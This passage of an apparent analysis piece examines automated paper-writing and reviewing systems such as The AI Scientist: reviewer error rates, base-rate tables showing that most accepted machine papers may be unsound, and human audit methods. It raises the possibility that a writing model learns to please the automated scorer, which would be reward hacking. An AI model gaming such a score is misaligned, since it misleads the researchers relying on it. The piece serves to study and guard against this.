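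Part of the gain came from telling the model how its work would be scored. When Zhao and colleagues asked the model to improve a paper's likely impact without showing it the criteria, borderline papers gained 1.24 points instead of 3.33. The criteria may have helped the model improve the papers, or may only have helped it write what the scorer rewarded. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this by asking people to compare papers revised with and without the criteria. There is also no evidence yet that the revised papers would receive more citations, which the score was originally meant to predict.

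### Why most papers that pass may be unsound

A system that writes papers cheaply can produce many bad papers for every good one, so a reviewer's false accepts matter more. The AI Scientist's reviewer had a false accept rate of 52% and a false reject rate of 17% on human-written papers from 2025. Suppose it had the same error rates on 1,000 machine-written papers, of which 100 were sound. It would pass 83 of the sound papers and 468 of the 900 unsound ones, so 85% of the 551 papers it passed would be unsound.

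In general, if *p* is the share of sound papers in the batch, *f* is the false accept rate and *m* is the false reject rate:

unsound share of papers that pass = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *p*(1 − *m*)]

The table applies this formula to the final reviewer, to the version that had instructions to reject when uncertain, and to a human committee with the error rates from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment:

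| Sound papers in the batch | Automated reviewer | Version told to reject when uncertain | Human committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% unsound | 85% unsound | 87% unsound |
| 10% | 85% unsound | 73% unsound | 76% unsound |
| 30% | 59% unsound | 42% unsound | 45% unsound |

A human committee would also accept mostly unsound papers if very few in the batch were sound. Conferences avoid this partly because authors usually submit only work they think has a reasonable chance of acceptance, while an automated system may submit everything it produces.

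In these figures, conference acceptance stands in for soundness, although conferences also reject sound papers for being unoriginal. The figures also depend on the reviewer making errors as often on machine-written papers as on human ones. The reviewer gave The AI Scientist's earlier papers low scores, so its false accept rate on machine-written papers may be lower than 52%. But if only 10% of papers are sound, that rate would have to fall to about 9% for even half of the papers that pass to be sound.

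Reviewing the papers again with the same model might not help much. A second reviewer with the same error rates but independent mistakes would reduce the share of unsound papers from 85% to 78%. If it made the same mistakes as the first, the share would stay at 85%.

### What human checks would catch the problem

Experts could estimate how many unsound papers pass by checking a random sample of those the reviewer accepted. If 85% were unsound, a sample of 30 would contain about 26 unsound papers, and the estimated percentage would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The sample must be random, because developers who pick the most promising papers, as they did for the workshop, learn only about those papers. Experts should also check some of the rejected papers to see how many good ones the reviewer rejected.

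The experts shouldn't know the automated scores, and they need the code, data and experiment logs as well as the paper. The workshop reviewers could not realistically have discovered from the paper alone that 57% of the test problems were also in the training data. Someone who compared the two sets could have found this quickly.

Experts could test whether newer models write better papers by scoring papers from old and new models in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. Yamada and colleagues compared 11 models using at most six papers from each, so the experts would have to read no more than 66 papers. If human scores rose with the models' release dates as the automated scores did, the scaling claim would be much stronger.

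To test a revision system, people should compare the original paper with two others: the last revision, rather than the highest-scoring one, and a revision made without the reviewer's feedback. Developers would have to repeat these checks on new papers as the system changes, because a writing model that keeps learning from the same reviewer may find new ways to raise its score.
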